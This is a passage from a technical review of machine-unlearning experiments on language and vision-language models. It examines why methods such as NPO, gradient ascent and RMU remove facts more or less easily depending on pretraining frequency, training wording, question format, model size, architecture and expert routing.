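For real facts, frequency in pretraining could explain some of the differences between families. Developers collect and filter their data differently, so the same fact may appear at very different rates in the training data of two models of the same size. This might be why Qwen3-8B's recall of Harry Potter text is poor compared with Llama-3.1-8B's. But Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral AI have not published the full corpora behind their main models, so researchers cannot count how often a fact appears, as they can for OLMo.

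A high score before unlearning is a poor substitute for a count of how often the material appeared in pretraining. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology, yet NPO removed more of Qwen's score. If Qwen scored higher because it had seen the material more often, its knowledge should have been harder to remove. But the higher score could equally have come from better reasoning or more practice with multiple-choice questions.

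Even published counts would need adjusting for corpus size. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted texts less well when trained on the larger corpus. A fact that occurs 1,000 times in Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens has the same relative frequency as one that occurs about 33 times in 500 billion.

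Memorization also depended on when the text appeared in training. Wei and colleagues found that the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized text inserted only in the first quarter of training. It memorized more when the text was inserted only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. Two models could therefore retain a fact to different degrees even if it appeared equally often in their training data.

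No published experiment appears to test directly whether longer pretraining or a larger token budget makes the same facts harder to unlearn. Wei and colleagues ran unlearning only on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, and did not use NPO. All three of their methods damaged the model's memory of similar texts that it should have kept.

Two studies of other kinds of training suggest ways that heavy pretraining could make a model family look resistant to unlearning, though neither tested unlearning itself. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more fragile under later updates, which would make collapse more likely. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) finds that models pretrained on more data return more readily to their earlier behaviour after alignment training, which would make suppressed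 content more likely to return.

Researchers could test this directly with the Hubble models. A biography inserted 256 times among 500 billion tokens has roughly the same relative frequency as one inserted 64 times among 100 billion. They could tune NPO separately for the two models and compare how hard each biography is to remove. If the difficulty were the same, relative frequency would be a better predictor than the raw count. If the biography were still harder to remove from the model with more pretraining, the length of training would probably matter in its own right.

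Pretraining frequency cannot directly explain the differences that Ly found on TOFU, because TOFU's authors are fictional and should not appear in any family's pretraining data. Pretraining could still have an indirect effect, because it determines how familiar a model is with the cities, genres and kinds of names in the answers. This familiarity affects how easily the model learns about the authors and what it guesses once it has unlearned them.

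TOFU has been public since 2024, so its questions may be in the web data used to pretrain newer models. A retain-only model could then answer some questions about the authors left out of its fine-tuning data. Turani and colleagues' retain-only models had lower forgetting scores for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 than for Llama 3, which is consistent with this exposure, but better guessing or different tokenizers could produce the same differences. Testing each model before any fine-tuning, on both the TOFU questions and new questions about newly invented authors, would help distinguish these explanations.

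## How fine-tuning and instruction tuning store what must later be removed

In most unlearning experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. Chew and colleagues found that such facts fade faster than facts from pretraining, but that some fine-tuned facts are much harder to remove than others. The difficulty depends on how many wordings of a fact the model was trained on and which other facts appeared in the same passage. Instruction tuning, which most tested models also went through, could matter too, but the evidence is only indirect.

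### The same facts in different wordings

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on identical facts and varied only the text that expressed them. Their Eval-DU+ dataset contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, written as plain sentences such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". TOFU+ adds paraphrases to TOFU's questions and answers. Depending on the experiment, they trained a model on either one or three wordings of a fact.

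The team then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts from Eval-DU+, or 40 from TOFU+. They tested gradient ascent and task vectors, but not NPO. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the original model.

Both methods can run for a short or a long way, so the team scored the whole course of unlearning:

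1. Save the model at many points, for instance after every five steps of gradient ascent.
2. At each point, measure the probability that the model gives to the right answer in a new wording, separately for the forget facts and the retained facts.
3. Divide both scores by their values before unlearning, so that each starts at 1.
4. Plot the retained score against the forget score and take the area under the curve.

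If forget and retained knowledge fall at the same rate, the curve is a diagonal and the area is 0.5. If the model loses every forget fact before any retained one, the area is 1. If 70% of the retained score is left when half of the forget score has gone, the area is 0.60, with straight lines between the points. A score of 0.60 therefore still means considerable damage to retained knowledge.

These are the areas for gradient ascent with one text per forget fact:

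| Wordings in training | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Three for forget facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Three for retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Three for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

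Paraphrasing only the forget facts made them harder to remove in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered both methods with one or three texts per forget fact. The exception was Qwen3-4B on Eval-DU+ with task vectors and three texts, where the area rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Paraphrasing only the retained facts helped in 19 of 20 comparisons, and paraphrasing everything helped in 18, with ties in the rest. Many of the differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the scores have no error estimates, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference.

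The benefit of paraphrasing everything is less clear on an absolute scale. Before unlearning, the Llama-2-7B model that had learned one wording per fact averaged 0.47 on new wordings, and the model that had learned three averaged 0.68. When gradient ascent had cut the score on the Eval-DU+ forget facts to 0.1, their scores on the retained facts were 0.16 and 0.15, so both had lost most of what they were supposed to keep.

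Paraphrasing also changed how often each model trained on a fact. Llama-2-7B trained for five epochs in either case, so a fact with three wordings appeared 15 times and a fact with one wording appeared five times. Paraphrased facts could therefore be harder to unlearn because of repetition, as in the GPT-2 experiment of Krishnan and colleagues, rather than varied wording. A control that repeated one sentence three times per epoch would separate the two explanations.

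The wording also changed the ranking of the model families. Gradient ascent separated the facts to be forgotten from the retained facts best in Llama-2-7B and worst in Gemma-2-2B when every fact had one wording, but this order reversed when the retained facts had three wordings. Within Gemma-2-2B, changing the wording moved the area from 0.52 to 0.69, while the three models differed by only 0.05 when every fact had one wording. A researcher who had used only one of these training texts could have attributed the effect of its wording to the model family.

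This cannot directly explain Ly's results, because standard TOFU trains every family on the same wording. It could matter for knowledge from pretraining, since one developer's corpus may describe a fact in many ways and another's in only a few. Wu and colleagues suggest this as a reason models differ, but they could not test it without access to the corpora.

### Single facts inside mixed passages

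Real text rarely presents facts one at a time. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on passages that each covered everything about one person, with three versions of every passage. They tried to remove either single facts scattered across the passages or all the facts from a few passages. In a third version of the experiment, each fact in a passage had its own sentence.

| Training passages and facts to remove | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ |
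|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed passages, single facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Mixed passages, whole people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| One fact per sentence, single facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | not tested | not tested |

Gradient ascent could hardly separate a single fact from the rest of its passage. Wu and colleagues name one exception, Llama-2-7B on TOFU+, which scored 0.58 with gradient ascent and about 0.50 with task vectors. In the appendix, Qwen3-4B scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on Eval-DU+, which shows some separation, though poor, and slightly below 0.5 on TOFU+.

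Removing whole people worked better in all 20 comparisons. Giving each fact its own sentence helped in all 12 comparisons on Eval-DU+, although for Qwen3-4B the gains were at most 0.04. Wu and colleagues think mixed passages tie the facts together through shared wording. They cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a model trained on paraphrased biographies stored all of a person's details under the name, so that a change to one detail could easily affect the others.

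Adding a retain loss did not solve the problem. Llama-2-7B, trained with both gradient ascent and a retain loss, scored 0.52 to 0.56 for single facts in mixed Eval-DU+ passages and about 0.47 on TOFU+. NPO would probably have the same difficulty, because its fading weight could stop the damage earlier but could not by itself separate a birthplace from an occupation learned in the same sentence.

TOFU's standard splits remove whole authors, which is easier than removing only some facts about an author. A model that passes forget01 might still fail if it had to forget who an author's parents are but remember which books the author wrote.

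### Training past the point of fitting the data

Longer training could make facts harder to remove by fixing them more firmly, or easier to remove by organising them better. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* examines this through grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but does poorly on new data until a sudden improvement much later.

The clearest cases are image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters saved one copy of each network at the usual early stopping point and another after grokking, at around 500,000 steps. They then applied unlearning to both copies to make them forget some of the images in two classes. In one experiment, forgetting 15% of the images took the grokked copy five to eight steps and the early copy 15 to 20. With 50% to forget, the difference nearly disappeared.

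The claim that grokking reduces damage depends on the measure. For a ResNet, a common type of image network, gradient ascent on 15% of the images gave these results:

| Accuracy, before → after unlearning | Early copy | Grokked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Images to forget | 86.3% → 75.6% | 100% → 70.9% |
| Images to retain | 79.3% → 75.2% | 100% → 81.0% |
| New test images | 73.7% → 69.7% | 80.7% → 80.4% |

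The grokked copy ended with better scores in every row, and its test accuracy hardly changed. But relative to each copy's starting point, the grokked copy lost more retained accuracy per point of forgetting. It lost 19 points on the retained images for 29 points of forgetting, while the early copy lost 4 points for 11. The early copy's forget accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

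The language experiment used Phi-1.5 on TOFU and included NPO. Phi-1.5 never grokked as a whole, so the experimenters compared questions within one model. They trained it for 100 epochs and called a question "locally grokked" if its loss fell by less than about 0.01 after epoch 20. They compared these questions with those whose loss fell by more than 0.5 after that point. "Learned early" and "learned late" are more accurate names for the two groups, because this procedure does not detect delayed improvement on new data.

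The table gives extraction strength, where a lower score means more forgetting.

| Questions to forget | Before unlearning | After NPO, learned early | After NPO, learned late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.597 | 0.360 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 0.630 | 0.290 | 0.529 |
| 150 | 0.658 | 0.438 | 0.617 |
| 200 | 0.661 | 0.428 | 0.564 |

NPO removed the early-learned answers much more thoroughly, and those runs also had slightly higher extraction strength on the retain set, by 0.01 to 0.03. Family, architecture and pretraining were the same in every run, so the differences must come from the questions or from what the model had learned about them.

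The differences between the two groups may come from the questions themselves, which were not assigned to the groups at random. Answers that a model learns early may be more predictable or repeat more words from the question. The paper also lists identical starting scores for the two groups at every forget-set size. Two different sets of questions would be unlikely to match to three decimals, so these scores may be pooled averages, and part of the gap could have existed before NPO began.

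By contrast, Krishnan and colleagues' GPT-2 models learned the frequently repeated biographies sooner, but those biographies were harder to unlearn. Fast learning is therefore a poor predictor of easy unlearning unless researchers know why the model learned quickly.

### Training a model to be easy to unlearn

Developers can also prepare a model for unlearning while they train it. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, divide the training data into "revocable" data, which someone may later ask to remove, and stable data. Each training step rehearses a future removal:

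1. Take one step of gradient ascent on some revocable data, in a temporary copy of the weights.
2. At these shifted weights, compute the gradients that would raise the loss on the revocable data further and lower the loss on the stable data.
3. If the aim is also to prevent relearning, compute the gradient that would lower the loss on other texts in a similar style.
4. Return to the original weights and apply these gradients together with the ordinary training gradient.

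Writing GA(θ) for the weights after the rehearsed step, the method minimises

−L(GA(θ); revocable) + λ₁ L(GA(θ); stable) + λ₂ L(GA(θ); similar texts) + λ₃ L(θ; all data)

where L is the ordinary loss and the λs are weights that the developer chooses.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the prepared network's accuracy on the digit to forget had fallen to 50% when networks trained by other methods were still at about 75%. All the networks had similar accuracy on that digit before unlearning. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and two GPT-2 models, all fine-tuned on books and news, also began to forget sooner when prepared. Preparation added 13.7% to training time on average.

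The language results are better evidence of how fast the models forget than of whether the forgetting is useful. Duan and colleagues compare the methods statistically at the point where the prepared model's loss on the forget text first passes 20. A Llama 3 model that guessed uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.8. At a loss of 20, gradient ascent has made the model worse than random guessing on this text, whereas a model trained only on the retain data would still predict much of it. The evidence that preparation protects retained abilities comes from the image tasks.

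Preparation also made some forgotten text harder to relearn. Llama-3.2-1B unlearned a set of emails and was then fine-tuned on other emails in a similar style. Afterward, its loss on the forgotten emails was 5.24 if training had included the third gradient and 4.69 if it had not. For GPT-2, the losses were 8.04 and 7.40.

The method works only with gradient ascent, and the developer must guess which data people will want removed. Later training also gradually undoes the preparation, at least on MNIST, where rehearsal in the last quarter of training worked best. Still, the experiments make it plausible that two copies of one architecture, with the same pretraining and equal accuracy on the forget set, can respond very differently to unlearning. Two model families with equal scores before unlearning may therefore not start from equally favourable weights.

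### Facts that the model never learned

An experimenter can also misjudge forgetting if fine-tuning failed to teach the model the facts to be unlearned. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, two benchmarks with invented people, and found that it had barely learned their names and other personal details. If the model can't name such a person after unlearning, that is not evidence that unlearning worked.

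Kwon and colleagues trace the problem to the training questions. FIUBench has 20 questions per person and MLLMU-Bench has only one. Both ask about "the person in this image" without giving a name, so the model must recognise the person and recall the detail in one step. In a small experiment with a single identity, more questions produced better recall, up to a point. Recall was best when about 70% of the training questions gave the person's name.

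Their own benchmark, ReMem, uses 100 questions and 100 images for each of 20 invented people. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact personal detail in 91.5% of cases and the 13-billion-parameter version in 96.4%, compared with 13.3% and 11.3% before training. The team then unlearned a fifth of the data with NPO, using the same settings on both models. For questions that gave the person's name, the results were:

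| Exact answers after NPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| People to forget | 21.8% | 36.1% |
| People to retain | 50.5% | 63.0% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the larger model is harder to unlearn because it stores information more redundantly, but it also retained more about the people it was supposed to remember. The 7B model lost about 0.59 points on retained people for every point it lost on people it was meant to forget, and the 13B model lost about 0.55, using the overall scores above as starting points. The larger model may have changed less at the same learning rate, and a longer run could have produced the same result as in the smaller model.

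The team also ranked the true answer among all the answers in the dataset by the probability the model gave it. A score of 100 means the true answer ranked first, and 0 means last. NPO left both models between 50 and 53. A model with no knowledge would rank the true answer in the middle on average and score about 50, so these scores are closer to what successful forgetting should produce, though the team interprets them as a warning that the information remains hidden in the models.

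Researchers who compare families should therefore publish the scores from before unlearning, as Qwen3-8B's poor recall of the Harry Potter text also suggests.

### When the question changes form

A fact can also disappear from one kind of question and remain in another. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, call this form-dependent bias. They tried to remove knowledge about 200 real, well-known people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and tested it in four forms:

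- a direct question;
- a sentence with a blank to fill in;
- a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter;
- a direct question that the model has to answer one character at a time.

The table shows how far each method lowered the probability of the right answer, as a percentage change from the original model. For NPO, it also shows the change for people the model should still know. Refusal training and DPO, a preference-optimization method that favours a refusal over the real answer, used questions paired with answers, while gradient ascent and NPO used plain text about each person.

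| Form of the test | Refusal training, Llama | Refusal training, Mistral | NPO, Llama: forget / retain | NPO, Mistral: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −58 | −33 | −47 / −6 | −53 / −27 |
| Fill in the blank | −34 | −24 | −53 / −21 | −55 / −32 |
| Multiple choice | −6 | −11 | −20 / −7 | −3.5 / −1 |
| One character at a time | −19 | +3 | −17 / −5 | −80 / −72 |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, the form used in training, and much of the knowledge survived when questions took other forms. DPO followed the same pattern on Llama, with a drop of 49% on direct questions and 4% on multiple choice. On Llama, refusal training also lowered the probability of right answers to direct questions about retained people by 48%. The model had partly learned to refuse direct questions, whoever they were about.

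Forgetting from NPO transferred well from plain text to direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, but poorly to multiple choice. Ye and colleagues argue that NPO lowers the probability of particular tokens and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Training that makes "1947" less likely after text about Stephen King does not directly make the letter "A" less likely when "1947" is option A. Percentage drops somewhat understate forgetting on multiple choice because a model can guess. With four options per question, NPO's 20% drop on Llama would be about 30% of the score above chance.

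Which of the two models looks resistant depends on the question format. On direct questions, NPO removed slightly more from Mistral than from Llama, but also did more damage to the knowledge Mistral was meant to keep. On multiple choice, Mistral kept nearly everything. On character-by-character answers, Mistral seemed to forget most, but it lost almost as much about the people it was meant to remember, so the drop mainly reflects a lost ability to answer in that format. This same version of Mistral lost all measured utility in Ly's NPO run, and here too NPO severely damaged some abilities and left others nearly untouched.

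Test format also affects measures of general ability. Refusal training and DPO hardly changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, both multiple-choice tests, but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer.

Changing the unlearning method reduced the gap between question forms but didn't close it. Ye and colleagues' method edits one layer directly, so that the model treats the name of the person to be forgotten as someone else's name. It lowered the probability of right answers on direct questions by 71% on Llama and 59% on Mistral, but on multiple-choice questions by only 25% and 19%.

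### What instruction tuning might add

Ordinary training on different kinds of text can evidently produce the gap between forms, even without general instruction tuning. Both models in that experiment were instruction-tuned, but the GPT-2 models of Krishnan and colleagues had no general instruction tuning and showed a similar gap between questions and biographies.

Instruction tuning could still widen the gap through the chat template. It uses special markers to mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin, and each family has its own markers. If NPO then trains only on questions inside the template, the model could learn to suppress an answer when those markers are present, but might still give it when prompted in plain text.

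A template mistake could also look like resistance. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on the TOFU authors in its own chat template, but runs NPO with Llama's markers or with none. The model may give the answers a different probability in that format, and NPO's loss would depend on how far the probability moves from that starting value. Testing in the proper template could then show that most of the content is intact. Researchers could detect this mistake by testing every model with and without its template, both before and after unlearning.

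The retain loss may be another link. It usually trains the model to predict an answer token by token, whereas many instruction-tuned models were last trained with preference optimization, which compares whole answers. A retain loss on short factual answers does not directly preserve the tone, caution or formatting that preference optimization produced, and it may pull the model towards the style of the retain set. The model would then lose general ability even if NPO itself did little harm.

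A retain loss that penalises any change in the model's predictions, like the one in *ShadowBench*, should suit an instruction-tuned model better, but it also restricts weight changes more and can require a higher learning rate. The same model family could therefore look fragile or resistant depending on the retain loss.

This mismatch should matter less on TOFU, where the experimenter fine-tunes the model with the ordinary loss just before unlearning, than on WMDP, where the experimenter applies unlearning directly to the developer's model.

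Running the same recipe on a model's base version, which has had only pretraining, and on its instruction-tuned version would test the role of instruction tuning, but no such comparison appears to have been published. *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks, could support one, because its unlearning tasks, which build on OpenUnlearning, include both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. Wu and Zhou's results for the base version and Ly's for the chat version do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because their recipes also differed.

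A useful experiment would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on facts from pretraining to which they give similar probabilities. Newly taught facts would be less suitable because teaching them requires more fine-tuning, which could mask the difference between the versions. Researchers would run unlearning separately on each version with plain text and with questions in the chat template, tune the learning rate for each run, and test all four resulting models in both formats. If the instruction-tuned version kept more of the facts at the same loss of utility in every combination of formats, instruction tuning would be a likely cause of resistance. If it kept more only when tested in the format not used for unlearning, a more likely cause would be that suppression depended on the template.

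## Model size and architecture

A model's size or architecture could also affect how it responds to unlearning. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six models, from three families, that accept images as well as text. The results vary widely, but the models differ in much more than size and architecture.

### Six vision-language models under one recipe

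Sun and colleagues invented 60 people, each with face pictures, fingerprints, personal documents and attributes such as an address. They trained each model on about 10,000 questions about these people, then used seven methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to try to make it forget five of them. Before unlearning, each model correctly answered 98.57% of the direct questions about those five people (207 of 210, by calculation) and at least 99.7% of those about everyone else.

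The table shows the percentage of direct questions each model answered correctly after unlearning, first for the five people and then for the other 55. MMUN-Lang compares gradients on the forget and retain sets to select weights in the language part of the model, and changes only those weights.

| Model | Gradient ascent: forget / retain | NPO: forget / retain | MMUN-Lang: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|
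| Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.76 / 97.01 | 85.24 / 97.01 | 40.00 / 79.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.67 / 99.39 | 97.14 / 99.96 | 44.76 / 93.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.90 / 99.39 | 97.14 / 100.00 | 14.29 / 64.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.62 / 99.70 | 98.57 / 99.74 | 42.38 / 94.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.76 / 66.45 | 67.62 / 83.94 | 42.38 / 94.55 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.10 / 90.48 | 98.10 / 99.91 | not reported |

Gradient ascent had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the 13B version, it removed nearly half of the answers targeted for forgetting, but also a third of those meant to be retained. Llama-3.2-11B forgot roughly as much as LLaVA-1.5-13B and retained far more. Sun and colleagues conclude that capacity alone cannot explain the utility loss, and that architecture determines how much utility a model loses when it forgets.

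A simpler explanation may be that the learning rate was too low for LLaVA-1.5-7B and too high for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Every model used the same rate, 2 × 10^−5, for gradient ascent and NPO, and one pass through the forget set. The paper reports one result per combination, with no repeated runs.

NPO removed a substantial share of the answers only from LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its results are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues used a retain-only model as the NPO reference instead of the usual frozen copy of the starting model. Suppose an answer's log-probability is 10 nats lower in the retain-only model than in the starting model. At their β of 0.4, the NPO weight then starts at 1.96 instead of 1, and falls to 1 only when the answer has become as improbable as it is in the retain-only model. Until then, NPO should push at least as hard as gradient ascent. On Llama-3.2-11B, however, gradient ascent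 removed 40 points and NPO removed less than one. An undocumented difference between the two implementations could explain this gap, so the NPO results are weak evidence that these models resist NPO.

Even where gradient ascent worked, it did not remove the model's knowledge of the person. Llama-3.2-11B became worse at giving a person's attributes but better at naming the person from an attribute, a document or an image. Its score on those reverse questions rose from 56.36% to 74.55%. Longer replies could account for some of the rise, because the scoring rule counts any reply that contains the right answer as correct.

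A model family's tendency to answer yes can also look like resistance to unlearning. In one test, the model must say whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, and the right answer is always yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 100% on this test for the five people after nearly every unlearning method, but it had also answered yes to all 480 such questions before it learned about any of them. Sun and colleagues therefore exclude the LLaVA scores on this test from their conclusions.

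### Larger models do not consistently resist more

The three Qwen3-VL models allow the clearest comparison of model sizes, but their ranking depends on the unlearning method. Under MMUN-Lang, the 8B model forgot the most and lost the most retained knowledge, while the 4B model forgot the least. Under NPO, the 2B model forgot the most. After MMUN-Lang, both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 gave the same share of direct answers, but the larger model named the five people from other evidence more often (21.82% against 11.82%). Sun and colleagues conclude that neither the direction nor the strength of a size effect carries over from one architecture to another.

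The direction of the size effect also changes with a smaller forget set. When Sun and colleagues used MMUN-Lang to remove one person instead of five, the 2B Qwen model forgot the most and the 8B model the least. The 2B model still scored 14.29% on direct questions (6 of 42), and the 8B model scored 26.19% (11 of 42).

Kwon and colleagues tested the same two LLaVA models and found that NPO removed more from the 7B version than from the 13B version, the reverse of the order here. As they increased the share of the data to forget from 5% to 20%, the 13B model's utility stayed fairly flat while the 7B model's dropped, especially under gradient ascent with a retain loss. They suggest that redundant weights in a larger model absorb the damage.

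In Sun and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent without a retain loss heavily damaged LLaVA-1.5-13B, which seems to contradict the idea that larger models are more robust. When they added a retain loss, the model kept 98.74% of the answers it was meant to retain, but it also forgot much less, keeping 82.86% of the answers it was meant to forget. A larger model may therefore be more robust only when the objective also protects what it should keep.

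Text-only results also suggest that larger models keep more utility after unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* fits power laws to models fine-tuned on the same benchmark data. Exact reproduction of the answers grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.269, and recall under paraphrase to the power 0.111. A model ten times larger would score about 1.9 times as high on exact reproduction but only 1.3 times as high on paraphrases. After unlearning with SimNPO or the paper's own method, models of all sizes had similar forget scores, and the larger ones kept more utility. Krishnan and colleagues found more residual knowledge in larger GPT-2 models, but the learning rate and retain weight also changed with model size.

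### What changes along with the architecture

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama-3.2-11B differ in more than network design. LLaVA-1.5 builds on a language model derived from Llama 2, while Llama-3.2-11B builds on Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary about four times as large and had far more pretraining. Their instruction tuning, image encoders and image training data also differ. The number format may differ too. Sun and colleagues list FP16 for the LLaVA models and BF16 for the others, but they say elsewhere that every model ran in BF16. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, so it can round away small weight updates.

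The design itself combines many choices. LLaVA-1.5 places image features in the prompt as if they were tokens, whereas Llama-3.2-11B reads them through separate attention layers. Sun and colleagues do not vary any of these choices alone, and neither do the text-only comparisons of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral by Ly and by Turani and colleagues. At least three features could plausibly affect unlearning:

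- Tied embeddings. Some models use one matrix both to read tokens and to score the next token. Lowering the output score of "Riga" through that matrix then also changes how the model reads "Riga" in a prompt. Llama-3.2-1B and 3B tie the two and Llama-3.1-8B does not, so a size comparison within Llama 3 changes this feature too.
- Normalization. Qwen3 rescales the vectors that attention compares with one another, and Llama 3 does not. The same weight update could therefore change attention by different amounts.
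- Attention design. Llama-2-7B has separate key and value weights for every attention head, whereas Llama 3 shares them among groups of heads. An update to shared weights affects several heads at once.

These are possible mechanisms, and the comparisons above cannot show whether any of them matters.

### Activation scale and RMU

The size of a model's internal activations is a candidate mechanism with more direct evidence, though mostly for RMU. RMU takes the hidden state, the vector of activations that a layer produces, and pushes it towards a random direction whenever the model processes forget text. A second term keeps hidden states for retained text where they were. With h for the hidden state and u for a random direction of length 1,

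RMU forget loss = ‖h − c × u‖²

The coefficient c sets the length of the target vector and is usually 6.5. But hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, and their typical length also depends on the model. To match the target, the model has to lengthen a hidden state of length 2, but it has to shrink one of length 20 to about a third of its length as well as turn it.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU with c = 6.5 at each layer from 3 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In layers 3 to 10, the hidden states for forget text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it, and the model forgot. In later layers, they started longer than 6.5 and their length hardly changed, and RMU had little effect.

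Dang and colleagues also derive a best value for c from a linear approximation of the layers after the chosen one. If J is the matrix of that approximation and h̄ the average hidden state on forget text, then, apart from a small error term,

c = (‖Jh̄‖ / ‖Ju‖) × cosine of the angle between Jh̄ and Ju

All else being equal, longer hidden states therefore call for a larger c. However, this formula gives the c that changes the later layers' output least, which is a strange goal for a method meant to disrupt that output, so the experiments by layer are better evidence.

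Adaptive RMU replaces RMU's fixed target length, c, with a multiple of the hidden state's original length, five times in the reported results. At layer 7 of Zephyr, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 58.1% to 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for RMU. The advantage on hazardous knowledge was larger in later layers. But the new target is much larger than it needs to be to exceed the original length, so the gain may come partly from the target's size rather than from adapting it to the hidden state. Running RMU with a larger c in those layers would separate the two effects.

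For the other three models, Dang and colleagues report only Adaptive RMU. The table gives biology accuracy and then MMLU, both in percent.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
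| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |

At layer 7, all three models lost nearly all the knowledge the test measures, with modest side effects. Testing only layer 10 would suggest that Llama-3-8B is resistant and Mistral-7B is fragile. Scaling the target to the activations therefore did not remove the differences between models. Results also varied sharply between adjacent layers of the same model. Biology accuracy in Yi-6B was 26.1% at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9. Turani and colleagues similarly found that, in steering, Gemma and Qwen needed larger coefficients than Llama even after scaling.

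Activation scale directly affects RMU and steering because both specify a change in the hidden state, whereas NPO specifies a change in the probability of an answer. Llama, Qwen and Mistral all rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before computing the logits, so doubling its length at that point would leave the NPO loss almost unchanged. Scale could still affect NPO indirectly, because a longer vector needs a larger absolute change to turn by the same angle. A model with longer hidden states might therefore need a higher learning rate. Dang and colleagues did not test NPO, and their result cannot explain why NPO failed on Ly's Qwen3-8B and Mistral.

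### Mixture-of-experts models

In the models discussed so far, every token passes through all the weights of a layer. A layer in a mixture-of-experts model instead contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Unlearning can change the experts, which experts the router chooses, or both.

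Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, ran NPO on three such models.

| Model and content to forget | Forget score: before → after NPO | General or retained knowledge: before → after NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, hazardous knowledge | 0.539 → 0.258 | 0.595 → 0.248 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, hazardous knowledge | 0.490 → 0.239 | 0.567 → 0.247 |
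| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Harry Potter | 45.8 → 34.1 | 62.5 → 62.6 |

When the unlearning target was hazardous knowledge, both models fell to about chance on the forget questions and on MMLU, so they may simply have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept the knowledge it was meant to retain, but it also kept much of the Harry Potter material that unlearning was meant to remove.

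Xie and colleagues trace the collapse to uneven protection. An expert receives a gradient only from the tokens that the router sends to it. If it handles a share p_f of the forget tokens and a share p_r of the retain tokens, then for gradient ascent with a retain loss

gradient on the expert = −p_f × (average forget gradient) + λ × p_r × (average retain gradient)

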